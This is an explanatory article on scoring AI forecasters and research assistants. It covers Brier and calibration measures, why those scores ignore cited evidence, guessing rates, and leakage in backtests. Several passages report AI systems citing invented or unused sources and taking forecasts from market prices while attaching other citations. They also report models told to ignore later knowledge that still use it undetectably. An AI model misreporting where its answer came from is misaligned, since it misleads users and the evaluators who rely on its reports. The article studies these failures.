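# When good calibration hides bad evidence in AI forecasting and research assistants

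## What forecasting and accuracy scores measure

An AI forecaster gives a probability for a future event, such as a 70% chance that a central bank cuts interest rates at its next meeting. An AI research assistant searches for sources and writes an answer or a literature summary with citations. Both usually rely on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce new text. Their outputs overlap, because a forecast often comes with written reasoning and the sources behind it.

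Researchers grade forecasters by comparing their stated probabilities with what happened, and research assistants by checking their answers against known ones. Both methods produce an aggregate score, a single number that summarises performance over many questions. The calculation does not include the sources a system cites for its answers.

### From a question to a probability

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments for AI systems, known as bots, and enters simple bots of its own. One question from spring 2026 was whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March. The Metaculus bot searches the internet and gets back several paragraphs of news summary. It puts the summary into a prompt of about thirty lines, together with some background and the exact rules for deciding the outcome. Following the prompt, the language model writes down the time left, the outcome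 if nothing changes, a scenario that ends in No, a scenario that ends in Yes, and then a probability. The prompt includes a reminder that the world mostly changes slowly. The bot runs this prompt five times and submits a combination of the five answers.

Stronger entries use more steps. A system from the company Cassi AI came first in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 report on an ongoing test of AI forecasters. It breaks the question into sub-questions, writes search queries for each, and filters the results for relevance and recency. Several language models then forecast separately, and another model reads their reasoning and produces the final number.

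In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe all AI forecasting systems with one scheme. At time *t*, the system has a question and some information. It takes an action, such as a search, adds the result to its information, and repeats until it converts the final state into a probability. A bare language model that answers at once follows the same loop with a single step. The scheme's one strict condition is that the forecast may use only information available before *t*. A search that returns a later article breaks this condition, as does a model whose training text contained the outcome. Testing on events whose outcomes are still unknown avoids both problems.

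It is not obvious how much search contributes to a bot's score. In the spring tournament, Metaculus ran eleven bots on the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different research set-ups, including one with no research. The bot that used the AskNews search service scored higher than the bot without research, but their confidence intervals overlapped. This is weak evidence either way, and DeepSeek-R1 was already an old model by then.

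### From a question to a cited answer

A research assistant starts in much the same way. The user asks a question such as "does vitamin D prevent fractures in older adults?", and the system turns it into search queries. A retrieval program compares the queries with an index of web pages or papers and returns the passages that match best. The software adds these passages to the language model's input, and the model writes a summary with a citation after each claim. More elaborate systems, often sold as "deep research", check the results for gaps and search again, sometimes for many rounds.

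This procedure doesn't guarantee that a sentence comes from the passage cited after it. The model can write a sentence from what it learned in training and then cite a retrieved passage. A model without search generates its references from training alone, the same way it generates the rest of its text.

Examiners can mark a short factual answer right or wrong the same day, but they can't score a forecast until the outcome is known. A long literature summary has no answer key, so they rely on human or automated graders.

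### The scores

Accuracy is the simplest score:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of correct answers}}{\text{number of questions}}$$

A research assistant that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has an accuracy of 83%. For a yes-or-no forecast, any probability above 50% conventionally counts as a Yes. This discards most of the information in the forecast, since 51% and 99% get the same score.

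The Brier score keeps it. Write $p_i$ for the probability stated on question *i*, and $y_i$ for the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Over *N* questions,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores $(0.7-1)^2 = 0.09$ if the event happens and $(0.7-0)^2 = 0.49$ if it does not. Someone who always answers 50% scores exactly 0.25.

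Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen: of all the events given 70%, about 70% should occur. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The analyst sorts the forecasts into bins by stated probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

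$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\,\text{frequency}(b) - \text{average forecast}(b)\,\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of forecasts in bin *b*. If the whole record is ten forecasts of 70% and five of the events happen, the ECE is 0.20.

Discrimination is how well the stated probabilities separate the events that happen from those that do not. Its common measure has an unwieldy name, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), but a plain meaning, which Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, explain as a bet. Draw at random one event that happened and one that did not, and bet that the first had the higher probability. AUROC is the share of such bets one would win, with a tie counting as half:

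$$\text{AUROC} = P(p_{\text{happened}} > p_{\text{did not}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(\text{tie})$$

Random guessing scores an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation scores 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so halving every forecast would ruin a good forecaster's calibration without changing the AUROC.

A small invented record shows how the scores come apart. Ten events fall into two groups of five. In the first group four happen, and in the second group one does. Three forecasters can tell the groups apart to different degrees, or express it differently:

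| Forecaster | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 80% to the first group, 20% to the second | 80% | 0.16 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Gives 100% to the first group, 0% to the second | 80% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Gives 50% to everything | 50%, calling all ten Yes | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |

The last forecaster is perfectly calibrated but knows nothing about any particular event beyond the base rate. The forecaster who gives only probabilities of 0 or 1 discriminates as well as the best of the three but is badly calibrated. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, which is one reason forecasting tournaments and benchmarks favour it or a related score. Xu and colleagues state the aim as sharpness subject to calibration, where a sharp forecast is one close to 0 or 1.

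### Why honesty pays

The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster who wants the best expected score should state the probability they actually hold. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability *p* and reports *q*. With probability *p* the event happens and the penalty is $(1-q)^2$. Otherwise the penalty is $q^2$. The expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

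The second term on the right reflects the uncertainty of the event and does not depend on *q*. The first term is zero when *q* equals *p* and grows as *q* moves away from *p* in either direction. For a belief of 70%, an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% or hedging to 50% raises it to 0.25.

Some scoring rules that look sensible reward overstatement. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70%, but only 0.30 for reporting 100%.

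The same point applies to how developers train these systems. Sarfati and colleagues explain that a common method rewards a model only for right answers. It penalizes a confident error no more than a cautious wrong guess, so calibration can get worse while accuracy improves. Adding a Brier term to the reward corrects this by giving the model an incentive to report the confidence it has, but that confidence can still rest on a fabricated study.

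### How good AI forecasters are in late 2026

The best AI forecasters have recently become about as accurate as expert humans on ordinary questions that resolve within weeks or months. In an earlier report, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, was less accurate than superforecasters (people with long records of unusually accurate forecasts). Its Brier score was 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters.

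Both figures come from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing test. Its questions cover only events whose outcomes are still unknown, so, as Epoch AI points out, no answer can have been in a model's training data. Half of the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and software generates the other half from databases on subjects such as prices and conflicts. By July 2026 the institute could not statistically distinguish several systems from the superforecasters, and Cassi's was the first AI system to rank above them on the market questions.

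The superforecasters in that comparison made their predictions in July 2024, and the institute extrapolates from them, a method it concedes grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that these people forecast largely alone and with little updating, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and revise their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

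A respectable market score on ForecastBench can come mostly from one number in the prompt, the market price from ten days before the forecast is due. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) calculated that copying this price would score 70.93 on the benchmark's 0-to-100 scale, where answering 50% every time scores 50. In August the superforecasters had 75.6 and Cassi 76.6. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did demonstrably better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it.

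Metaculus avoids the stale baseline by recruiting ten professional forecasters ("Pros") each season and giving them the same questions as the bots. The score for each question is 100 times the logarithm of the bots' probability for the actual outcome divided by the Pros' probability for it. In the second quarter of 2025, the best bots averaged −20.03. On a yes-or-no question, that corresponds to giving the true outcome about 57% when the Pros gave it 70%. The gap shrank to −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports −0.26 for the newest round. A difference that small is consistent with the two teams being equally good (p = 0.935).

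Individually, the Pros still did better, with four of the ten ahead of every bot. Bots have done better in other contests. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reported that they took five of the top ten places in Metaculus's open summer cup in August, including first. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company but compared these results to those of exhibition matches. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, wrote in November that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top humans, though "equal" had better support than "beat". Alexander also reports that experts think AI still trails superforecasters on conditional questions, such as "if this party wins, how likely is a crash?"

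### Four questions about a source

Suppose a charity asks an AI system in March whether a country's regulator will approve a new malaria vaccine by 30 June. The system answers 80% and cites a 2023 trial by Okafor and Lind, which it says found that the vaccine cut severe malaria by 60%. (The vaccine, the trial and its investigators are fictional.) The regulator approves the vaccine in May, so the forecast has a squared error of 0.04. A reader who wants to know how far to trust the reasoning still has four questions to ask.

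Okafor and Lind may never have run a trial, and the model may have made up a plausible title for one. Anyone with access to a library catalogue can check whether the source exists.

*Citation support*, which many papers call citation correctness, means that the source backs the claim. The trial may be real but not support the claim, because it counted all malaria cases, including mild ones, or found a reduction of 16%. Checking for support requires reading the trial.

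A citation is *faithful* if the source both supports the claim and influenced what the system wrote. Even if the trial supports the forecast, the system may not have used it. Perhaps the search also turned up a news report that the health minister had promised approval, and the 80% came from there. Reading the forecast will not settle this, because a coherent written trace does not guarantee that the conclusion came from it, as Xu and colleagues warn. To find out, one has to remove the trial from the input, run the system again and see whether the answer and the reasoning change.

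Is it still valid? The journal may have retracted (formally withdrawn) the trial in 2025 after finding false patient records. The paper would still exist and report a 60% reduction, and it might well be what changed the forecast. An *evidence-level failure* is a No to any of the four questions, but a retraction counts against a forecast only if it came first. If the forecast was made in March 2026, a retraction in 2025 counts and one in April 2026 does not, although a reader who returns to the forecast in May needs to know about the later retraction.

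## Why a calibration score cannot see the evidence

Suppose a second AI system also gives the malaria vaccine an 80% chance of approval, but it cites a real trial that it read and relied on. When the regulator approves the vaccine, both systems get the same squared error, even if nobody ever ran the Okafor and Lind trial. More questions don't change this. Write $e_i$ for the evidence a system offers on question *i*, so that its full output is a list of pairs $(p_i, e_i)$. The Brier score, the ECE and the AUROC all have the form

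$$\text{score} = S(p_1,\dots,p_N;\; y_1,\dots,y_N)$$

and $e_i$ does not appear in it. Two systems that state the same probabilities on the same questions get the same score, even if one of them invents every source. A cleverer formula would not help as long as its only inputs were probabilities and outcomes.

Bad evidence often makes forecasts and their scores worse, so a poor score can be a sign of bad evidence. But inferring good evidence from a good score requires assuming that the system could not have reached those probabilities without sound sources, and that assumption is especially weak for calibration.

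### Splitting the Brier score

In 1973 Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into three parts, which meteorologists have long used to evaluate forecasts. His method groups forecasts by their stated probability. Group *k* contains $n_k$ forecasts, each with probability $f_k$, and the events happened in a share $o_k$ of them. The share across all *N* forecasts is the base rate, $o$.

Within one group, the average squared error is

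$$o_k(1-f_k)^2 + (1-o_k)f_k^2 = (f_k-o_k)^2 + o_k(1-o_k)$$

The algebra is the same as in the argument for honest reporting, with the observed frequency in place of the forecaster's belief. Averaging over the groups gives a two-part split that *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) credits to Sanders. Murphy's version splits the last term again. Because the $o_k$ average out to $o$,

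$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,o_k(1-o_k) = o(1-o) - \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(o_k-o)^2$$

and the whole score becomes

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(o_k-o)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{o(1-o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Despite its name, reliability measures calibration error, so zero is the best value. Resolution grows as the groups' frequencies move away from the base rate, and higher resolution improves the Brier score by lowering it. Uncertainty depends only on the events. It equals the Brier score of someone who always states the base rate, as *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) points out. A set of forecasts therefore beats that benchmark only if its resolution exceeds its reliability term.

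The ten invented events from earlier had a base rate of 50%, so their uncertainty term was 0.25. The forecaster who gave 80% and 20% had a reliability term of 0 and a resolution of 0.09, for a Brier score of 0.16 (0.25 + 0 − 0.09). The forecaster who gave 100% and 0% had the same resolution but a reliability term of 0.04, for a score of 0.20 (0.25 + 0.04 − 0.09).

If a forecaster always states the base rate, like the one who gave 50% to all ten events, all the forecasts fall into one group, and $f_1 = o_1 = o$. Reliability and resolution are then both zero, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated without using a source about any particular question. For this reason, Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call calibration "only a minimal requirement" for a predictor.

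Resolution is a better sign of knowledge, because a forecaster needs some information to tell likely events from unlikely ones. But that information need not come from the sources the forecaster cites. A system that copies a market price can have high resolution while citing an invented trial for every forecast. Resolution also ignores direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes that a classifier that is always wrong has the maximum resolution, and only its very poor reliability term shows the error.

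Other scoring rules don't measure the evidence either. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) derives the same three terms for proper scoring rules in general, and *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) does so for a broad family of loss functions that includes the squared error. In both decompositions, every term depends only on the forecasts and outcomes.

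### Two hundred forecasts at 70%

Suppose a system makes 200 forecasts and gives each event a 70% chance. It relies on sound sources for 100 of them, and 80 of those events occur. It relies on bad sources for the other 100, and 60 occur.

| Forecasts | Events that occur | Brier score at 70% | Brier score at the group's own rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with sound sources | 80 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 100 with bad sources | 60 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
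| All 200 | 140 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

Since 140 of 200 is 70%, pooled calibration is perfect and the ECE is zero. But the forecasts are 10 points too low where the sources are sound and 10 points too high where they are bad, and these errors cancel when the forecasts are pooled.

A system that forecast 80% for one group and 60% for the other would score 0.20 instead of 0.21. The 0.01 difference is the resolution that the system scoring 0.21 failed to achieve, since each group's rate is 0.1 from the base rate and $0.1^2 = 0.01$.

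Chance alone produces differences of that size. Each forecast of 70% has a squared error of either 0.09 or 0.49, and with these frequencies the standard deviation is about 0.18. The standard error of the average over 200 questions is therefore

$$\frac{0.18}{\sqrt{200}} \approx 0.013$$

which is larger than the gap. It would take roughly 1,300 questions to bring the standard error down to half of 0.01.

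An analyst can estimate the gap more precisely by comparing the two sets of forecasts question by question on the same events, because some of the luck then affects both equally. The standard error of the difference falls to about 0.006, which makes the gap 1.6 standard errors, still short of the usual threshold of about two. The analyst can make this comparison only if somebody has already produced the better forecasts.

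### Calibration within groups

One reply is that the fault lies in the pooling, and that evaluators should check calibration separately within groups. Computer scientists call the stricter requirement *multicalibration*. For every group *G* in some chosen collection and every stated probability *p*,

$$P(\text{event happens} \mid \text{forecast} = p,\; \text{question in } G) \approx p$$

This works well on the 200 forecasts. If a group of 100 forecasts were calibrated, about 70 events would occur, with a standard error of 4.6. The observed counts of 80 and 60 are each 2.2 standard errors from 70, and the gap between them is more than three times its standard error. This is fairly clear evidence of a problem, from the same 200 outcomes that were too few to distinguish a score of 0.21 from one of 0.20.

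But an evaluator can form these two groups only after someone has opened the sources and labelled them sound or bad. Labels that take less work, such as the topic of the question, help only to the extent that they correlate with the quality of the evidence. Suppose there are 100 economics questions, 80% of them with sound sources, and 100 health questions, 20% of them with sound sources. Events then occur at rates of 76% for economics and 64% for health, each 6 points from the forecast. With a standard error of 4.6 points, neither topic would look unusual.

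An analyst can't avoid the labelling by trying every possible split, either, because one split separates the 140 events that happened from the 60 that did not. That split would make any forecaster look badly miscalibrated unless they had forecast only 0% and 100%. The analyst has to form the groups using information that does not depend on the outcomes.

Even when the evidence is labeled correctly, comparing the labeled groups may reveal no calibration error. Suppose the system takes its probabilities from a market price and attaches sources afterwards, and 70 of the 100 events in each group occur. Both groups are perfectly calibrated, although half of the forecasts cite bad sources. Calibration within groups measures how much the bad evidence reduced accuracy, and here it had no effect. Readers could still use the labels to see which citations not to trust.

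### Calibration without knowledge

*On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) recounts that Philip Dawid proposed calibration in 1982 as a test for weather forecasters, and that someone who knows the true probabilities will always pass it in the long run. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a "charlatan" who knows nothing about the weather, not even the base rate, can pass it too.

In this setting, the forecaster states a probability of rain each day and then learns whether it rained. If an adversary controls the weather and knows the forecaster's method, any fixed rule fails, because the adversary can make it rain whenever the rule gives less than 50% and keep it dry otherwise. The charlatan gets around this by randomising, since the adversary may know the method but not the result of today's coin toss.

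In a version that Foster published in 1999, the forecaster divides the range from 0 to 100% into narrow bands and records how often it has rained after forecasts in each band. If the recorded frequency for some band falls within that band, or a band is still unused, the forecaster uses that band today. Otherwise, every band has had either too much rain or too little. The lowest band can only have had too much and the highest too little, so there must be two neighbouring bands, say 30–40% and 40–50%, with too much rain in the lower one and too little in the upper one.

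The forecaster tosses a weighted coin to choose between the upper and lower bands. Rain would improve the upper band's record and worsen the lower band's, and a dry day would do the reverse. With the right weights, the expected improvement and worsening cancel out whether or not it rains. Random errors still build up, but more slowly than the number of days, so their share of the record shrinks towards zero. Narrower bands give finer calibration.

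More data would eventually have exposed the weaker score in the example of the 200 forecasts, but even unlimited data would not expose the charlatan. The charlatan's method needs a long series of questions with an answer after each one, and its forecasts may have little resolution. An AI developer who wants good calibration can get it more easily in other ways, such as by adjusting the stated probabilities afterwards (recalibration). The theorem still matters because it shows that calibration cannot prove knowledge, even in principle.

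Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that no test of a single forecaster can catch charlatans without also risking the rejection of real experts. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) describes the result as ruling out any "error-free" test that is immune to charlatans who randomise.

The reasoning comes from game theory. Fix the number of days, and take any test that passes a forecaster who reports the true probabilities at least 99% of the time, whatever those probabilities are. Now let the charlatan play against an adversary who chooses the probabilities. If the charlatan knew the adversary's choice, they could report it and pass 99% of the time. By the minimax theorem for games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who may randomise can guarantee as much without knowing the opponent's choice:

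$$\max_{\text{random forecasts}}\;\min_{\text{processes}} P(\text{pass}) \;=\; \min_{\text{processes}}\;\max_{\text{random forecasts}} P(\text{pass}) \;\geq\; 0.99$$

So there is a single random way of forecasting that passes at least 99% of the time against every process.

Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni extended this in 2008 to tests with no fixed end date whose verdict on any day depends only on the forecasts and outcomes so far. An uninformed forecaster can pass any such test that reliably passes informed forecasters. In *A nonmanipulable test* (2009), they constructed a test that an uninformed forecaster cannot reliably pass. Their earlier result implies that such a test has to use more than the forecasts and outcomes to date, for example what the forecaster's theory predicts for future days.

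These theorems apply to pass-or-fail tests that informed forecasters are sure to pass. They don't cover a cut-off such as "a Brier score below 0.15", because even someone who knows the true probabilities will fail to meet it when the events are close to coin tosses. Comparing forecasters also makes it harder for an uninformed one to pass. In Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart's cross-calibration test, an evaluator checks several forecasters together, looking separately at the days on which each gave a particular probability. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* reports that an informed forecaster is sure to pass this test, and that an uninformed one tested alongside them has a chance of passing only for an exceptional set of processes.

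Even without any labels, cross-calibration would also expose the problem in the 200 forecasts if a second system had given 80% to the questions with sound sources and 60% to the rest. It would show that the 70% forecasts left out something useful, but not that the sources were bad. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) replaces the test with a contract whose payment depends on the outcome, and examines whether informed forecasters will accept a contract that uninformed ones refuse. The methods in this literature are all meant to identify forecasters who know the probabilities, but a forecaster who knows them can still cite a retracted trial.

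### Calibrated language models and invented facts

Kalai and Vempala's title suggests that a well-calibrated forecaster has to make things up. Their theorem is about a different kind of calibration.

Kalai and Vempala consider a *base model*, a language model that has finished only the first stage of training, in which it learns to imitate a large body of text. The facts they consider are arbitrary, such as who ate a tuna sandwich last Tuesday and where. To make the model's task easier, they assume that the training text contains no falsehoods and that each document states at most one such fact. They also assume that no pattern in the text would help the model work out which unseen statements are true.

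Some facts appear in the training text exactly once. Under an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, their share approximates the chance that the next fact from the same source will be a new one. If 20% of the facts in the training text appear once, about 20% of the facts in future text will be ones the model has never seen. A model that reproduces the statistics of real text must therefore spend about a fifth of its output on facts it has not seen. It cannot tell which unseen statements are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that fifth will be false. With at least 99% probability over the choice of *n* training documents,

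$$\text{invention rate} \;\geq\; \text{share seen once} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300 \times \text{facts}}{\text{possible falsehoods}} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With a million documents, the last term is 0.007. If 20% of the facts appear once, calibration is perfect, and there are enough possible falsehoods to make the third term negligible, the model makes up facts at least 19% of the time.

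"Miscalibration" here compares how often the model generates a statement with how often that statement occurs in real text. If the model generates each of a thousand statements about lunches once in a million outputs, it is calibrated on them when together they make up one thousandth of real text. Half of them can be false, provided the true half occurs in real text twice as often as the model generates it. A system can be calibrated in this sense but not as a forecaster, or the reverse, so the theorem does not imply that a forecaster whose 70% predictions come true 70% of the time must invent a source.

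Calibration does not make invented references inevitable either. A published article usually appears many times in the training text, on its authors' web pages and in several indexes, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical necessity for a model to invent titles. They suggest other causes, such as the model's limited capacity to store what it read. They also find no clear statistical reason for a model to misreport a document in its input, since someone could check the output against the document. This second finding applies to research assistants, which work largely from retrieved text.

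*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the bound to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". The result requires only a weaker form of calibration, which the paper notes a model could satisfy "without any knowledge of the language" by giving every possible text the same probability. Like the base-rate forecaster, such a model meets the calibration requirement without using evidence about individual cases.

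Kalai and colleagues also claim that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never invents anything, but it fails their calibration condition. Later stages of training can also make a language model less calibrated. OpenAI's curves for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before the later training and worse calibration after it.

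### Accuracy and guessing

Even if models could avoid inventing answers after the first stage of training, they still do it, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test them. A test that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise rewards guessing, because a guess might earn the point and "I don't know" never does. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined graded answers this way.

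Accuracy therefore has a similar blind spot to calibration. Two models with the same number of correct answers get the same accuracy, whatever they did on the remaining questions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, measured the difference. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Their test asked models 6,000 factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software, without access to search. The instructions told each model to answer only if it was confident. A grading model then sorted the replies into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted, and the company calculated

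$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{partially correct} + \text{incorrect} + \text{not attempted}}$$

This is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right, including those it answered partially or not at all. Artificial Analysis treats it as a measure of guessing, although the model may have learned some of the wrong answers as facts.

In November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy at 39%. Their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%, or about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions for GPT-5 and 39 for Grok 4. Someone comparing only their accuracy would have missed this difference.

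The models have changed since, and the differences between them have grown. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2 for accuracy on the updated test. At its maximum effort setting, Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol guessed on 55%.

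In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported that Google's model had an accuracy of 58% and a guessing rate of only 11%. The guessing rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Carbon's figures amount to about 5 wrong answers per 100 questions. At the same accuracy, a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's guessing rate would give about 25.

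Guessing can also change greatly from one model to its successor. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now gives accuracy on these questions a weight of 10% in the overall ranking of models, and avoiding wrong answers a weight of 5%.

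Artificial Analysis could measure guessing only because it recorded whether the model had declined to answer, which an accuracy score leaves out. The test did not involve sources, so a low guessing rate is no evidence that a model's citations are sound. To measure that, evaluators would have to record the citations and check them.

### Tournaments for people

Forecasting tournaments for people have the same limitation. Organisers score the probabilities, so a contestant who writes a careful explanation gets the same score as one who enters the same number with a mistaken explanation or none. A tournament often has thirty or more questions, and documenting sources for one leaves less time to improve the other forecasts. This scoring method suits the purpose of a tournament, which is to find accurate forecasters without having judges compare their arguments.

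Research on AI forecasters has kept this approach. Xu and colleagues limit their survey to systems whose predictions can be scored against outcomes, which excludes commentary without such predictions. A good score may be enough for a charity that needs only a probability, on questions much like those in the system's record. But if the charity cites the Okafor and Lind trial in a grant application, it relies on a part of the forecast that nobody scored.

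## Where a good forecasting score comes from when the evidence is bad

A system that cites an invented trial can still tell likely events from unlikely ones if it gets its information elsewhere. Its training data may include the outcome, or it may use the base rate for similar events, copy a market price, or find a page published after the event. Base rates and market prices help it forecast future events as well as score well on past ones. Outcomes in the training data and pages published afterward raise its score only when the event is already over, so they make tests unreliable without helping it forecast the future.

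### Outcomes remembered from training

Waiting for events to happen can take months or years, so researchers often *backtest* instead, asking the system to forecast past events as if from an earlier date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) catalogues the ways this goes wrong. The most obvious is that the model may remember the outcome.

Telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models more than 400 questions from Metaculus tournaments and instructed them to use only knowledge from before January 2023. Some of the questions had resolved before any of the models' training cutoffs, and the rest after all of them. If the instruction had worked, the models would have scored about equally well on both sets, but it closed only 48% of the gap between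 them.

The later questions were only slightly harder, judging by human forecasters' Brier scores of 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one. Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data they date to January 2025, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204. DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 on events that neither model could have seen.

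Reading the models' reasoning would not have exposed their use of knowledge about later events. An automated audit found no mention of later events in about 98% of the written reasoning. When asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that a rough starting point might be 10–20%, then answered 4%. A careful forecaster might have gone that low without knowing the outcome, so the reasoning in this case doesn't show whether the model knew it.

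Li and colleagues found that each model's Brier score worsened at its own training cutoff, rising by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes a test for economic and financial forecasts. The analyst asks the model which way a past value moved, records the probability the model gives its answer, and checks whether the model's forecasts are more informative where this probability is high. If they are, memory is probably contributing.

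Testers can avoid the problem by choosing events that happened after a model's training data ended, but developers' stated dates are only a guide to when that was. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they told the model that its cutoff was November, it gave the exact date of the 15 November meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi. The researchers concede that it may have guessed, since newspapers had reported the plan in October. A model's release date is a safer limit than its stated cutoff.

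### Base rates

A forecaster can achieve a lot of discrimination by using a different base rate for each type of question instead of a single rate for every event. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Kevin Murphy (2026) calculated such rates for the ForecastBench questions that software generates from databases. Swimming world records went unbroken 99% of the time, and tenfold spikes in armed conflict almost never happened.

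Murphy reports scores on the Brier Index, which is

$$100 \times \left(1 - \sqrt{\text{Brier score}}\right)$$

so answering 50% every time scores 50. Submitting only the base rates scored 58.3 on 200 of these questions, while Murphy's own system, which searches the web and consults databases, scored 62.7. About two thirds of its advantage over constant answers of 50% was therefore available without reading anything about the particular question.

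Brier scores can also be low simply because the events are rare. Paleka and colleagues imagine a papal election with 100 cardinals and a separate question on whether each will be elected. Giving every cardinal 1% yields a Brier score of 0.0099. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. That forecast is far more useful, but its score is 0.0085, barely lower.

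Evaluators can deal with this by comparing forecasters' scores with the score from predicting the base rates, a baseline that is harder to beat than it sounds. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Nel in which leading models answered 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi and mostly did worse than the base rate.

Using base rates is good forecasting practice, but if a system takes its 80% from the regulator's usual approval rate and then cites Okafor and Lind, it misleads the reader about where the number came from.

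### Copied market prices

A system can also take its forecast from people who have done the research. Often the developer puts a prediction market's price in the prompt. If not, the system may find the price by searching or have learned it in training. Paleka and colleagues cite a question on the prediction site Manifold about whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasoning since May 2023, so a claim that a model "matches human forecasters" on such a question may be circular.

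Like Dominus, Murphy found that copying earns a good score. On 200 ForecastBench market questions from autumn 2025, using the market price alone as the forecast gave a Brier Index of 81.5. Combining those prices with base rates for the database questions gave an overall score of 69.9 without a language model. Of the four AI agents in the comparison, only Murphy's own did significantly better, by 3.4 points. In April 2026, a version of Gemini 3 Pro that received the crowd forecast and did no searching scored 0.1 points below the leading AI system on the public leaderboard. Because it did not search, any source it cited would have come from memory.

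Paleka and colleagues recommend measuring a system's edge over the crowd, in which case the system may as well see the market price. The price used for the comparison must not reflect news the system could not have had, so *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) tests models without search against the price on the day their training data ended, not the closing price.

### Pages written after the event

In a backtest, researchers usually restrict the search engine to pages from before the forecast date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works on 393 resolved Metaculus questions. The researchers generated 10 to 20 searches for each question and set the date filter to the day it opened. A language model then graded about 100 pages per question for information from after that date. Its grades matched human ones 76% of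 the time, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with later information | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one page giving a major clue | 71% | 81% |
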